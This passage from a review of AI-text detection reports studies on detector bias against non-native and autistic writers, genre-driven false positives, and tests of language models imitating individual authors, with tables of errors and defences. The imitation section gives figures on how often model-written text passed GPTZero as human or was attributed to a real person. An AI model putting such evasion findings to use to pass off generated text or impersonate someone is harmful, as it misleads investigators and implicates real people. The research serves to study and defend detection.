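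The study also does not measure bias against non-native writers directly, because it has no native writers for comparison. It leaves out commercial detectors, which schools are more likely to use. The 2023 result is therefore still the clearest evidence of a gap between native and non-native writers, but it is too old to show how large the gap is for current products.

Evidence about other groups is weaker. Autistic writers have reported false accusations of using AI, and *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested whether a detector flags their writing more often, using about 60,000 Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After allowing for length, predictability and other features, the odds of being flagged were 25% higher for posts from the autism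 forums. With every post cut to 300 words, the odds were 50% higher.

The forums differ in subject, so the gap may not come from autistic people's style. Predictability doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average. The detector is from 2019, and newer ones may not have the same gap.

Teachers can also accuse students without using a detector. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. Such a survey can't show whether the difference comes from biased software or biased judgement.

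Whether a detector wrongly flags human writing can depend more on the kind of text than on who wrote it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* reports that literature reviews are particularly prone to false positives, presumably because they are formal and formulaic. The same detector might flag a researcher's literature review and clear their e-mail.

### Imitation of a particular person

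A generator that copied one person's habits could mislead both a detector and an investigator who compares authors. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this with 400 ordinary writers. They gave language models a summary of a text by one of these people, with or without five samples of that person's writing, and asked for a new version. An attribution model then listed the five likeliest authors. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators, along with the share of its texts that the commercial detector GPTZero called human:

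| | News | E-mails | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author in top five, person's own texts | 94.9% | 79.8% | 89.7% | 95.5% |
| Author in top five, summary only | 87.7% | 28.9% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Author in top five, summary and samples | 92.2% | 59.6% | 35.6% | 44.3% |
| GPTZero says human, summary only | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero says human, summary and samples | 20.5% | 54.3% | 20.8% | 18.7% |

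The summary supplied the subject, so the second row shows how far subject alone can mislead an attribution model. For news, subject was nearly enough to mislead it because the journalists covered different topics. The samples added less than five points, so the 92.2% is very weak evidence that Gemini copied anyone's style. For blogs, the samples added 25 points, but the imitations still scored 51 points below the bloggers' own posts.

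News and e-mail look easier to imitate partly because of their tone. Wang and colleagues found that the models often defaulted to a generic, fairly formal tone, which suits both genres better than it suits forum posts and blogs, which are informal and vary more from person to person. On a separate set of style features, giving the models writing samples brought the imitations closer to the target author, but the author's own texts were closer still. Varying the number of samples between two and ten made little difference, so the models don't seem to have lacked examples.

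GPTZero still detected most imitations, except in e-mail, where it classified more than half of Gemini's texts as human. It classified 17% of GPT-4o's e-mails as human, and Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero was better adapted to OpenAI's models.

Later models did little better in a stricter test (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*). The test used 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. For each reviewer, six models received three reviews and wrote an imitation about a different type of product. An imitation passed if its LUAR vector was about as close to those of the samples as the vectors of two real reviews by one author usually are to each other. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, and the other five models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, passed between 0% and 2.5% of the time.

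Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under each of two prompts, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples. When Gupta and Ishihara split the same people's real reviews into two sets, only 58 sentences matched. Repeated sentences bring two LUAR vectors closer even if the model hasn't imitated the person's writing habits. An investigator who has the samples can find the copying with a simple search. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the low pass rates may not last.

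### Errors and defences

The table lists each change with the best evidence for it. The row on polishing and rewording uses the earlier tests with peer reviews.

| What changes | Features affected | Main error | Best evidence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Hybrid features, and style features that count spaces or line breaks | Misses generated text | Voznyuk and Grabovoy: 42–58% of one detector's correct decisions reversed | Give all texts the same layout |
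| Subject or genre | Probably content and style together | Accuses people, or misses generated text if the cut-off is too high | Shen and colleagues: 60.4% of human texts scored at least 0.95 | Test on held-out domains; set the cut-off on local human texts |
| Writer's English | Vocabulary and style | Accuses people | Park and colleagues: the same edits moved two detectors in opposite directions | Report false positives by group |
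| Polishing or rewording by a model | Style, much more than content | Accuses people who polish; misses reworded generated text | Chen and colleagues: Fast-DetectGPT flagged 53.1% of reviews with human content | Score ideas and wording separately |
| Imitation of a person | Topic and content, more than style | Attributes generated text to a real person | Gupta and Ishihara: 32.5% passed for one model, at most 2.5% for five | Search for copied sentences; compare style separately from content |

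Standardising the layout has the clearest support of these defences. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa detectors on the preprint abstracts and tested them on the four collections without the layout difference. Standardising the layout before training raised their average macro-F1 from 0.333 to 0.652. Detectors tested on the same collection they were trained on scored 0.074 lower on average, but much of their earlier accuracy had depended on line breaks.

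A detector that does poorly on a held-out domain can be partly repaired with a few examples from that domain. Shen and colleagues adapted a detector using only ten human and ten generated texts from the new domain, then combined the adapted detector's scores with the original's. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of generated texts detected from 58.8% to 69.0%, compared with 80.1% on familiar domains. Adding more training collections also helped but did not close the gap between new and familiar domains.

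Combining features is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Liu and colleagues (2024) combined five scores based on word probabilities to identify which model had produced an academic text. The combination achieved an F1 of about 0.36, compared with between 0.22 and 0.28 for the best single score and more than 0.81 for RoBERTa. All five scores measure much the same thing, so this is a poor test of combining different families of features. Shan and colleagues came closer to testing that by averaging style features with EditLens, with mixed results.

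Checking for bias requires far more texts than most institutions have. At the usual 5% significance level, a university would need about 16,000 human texts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between the Reddit forums (false positive rates of 1.9% and 1.5%). Developers could run such a test more easily and publish each group's false positive rate alongside the overall rate.
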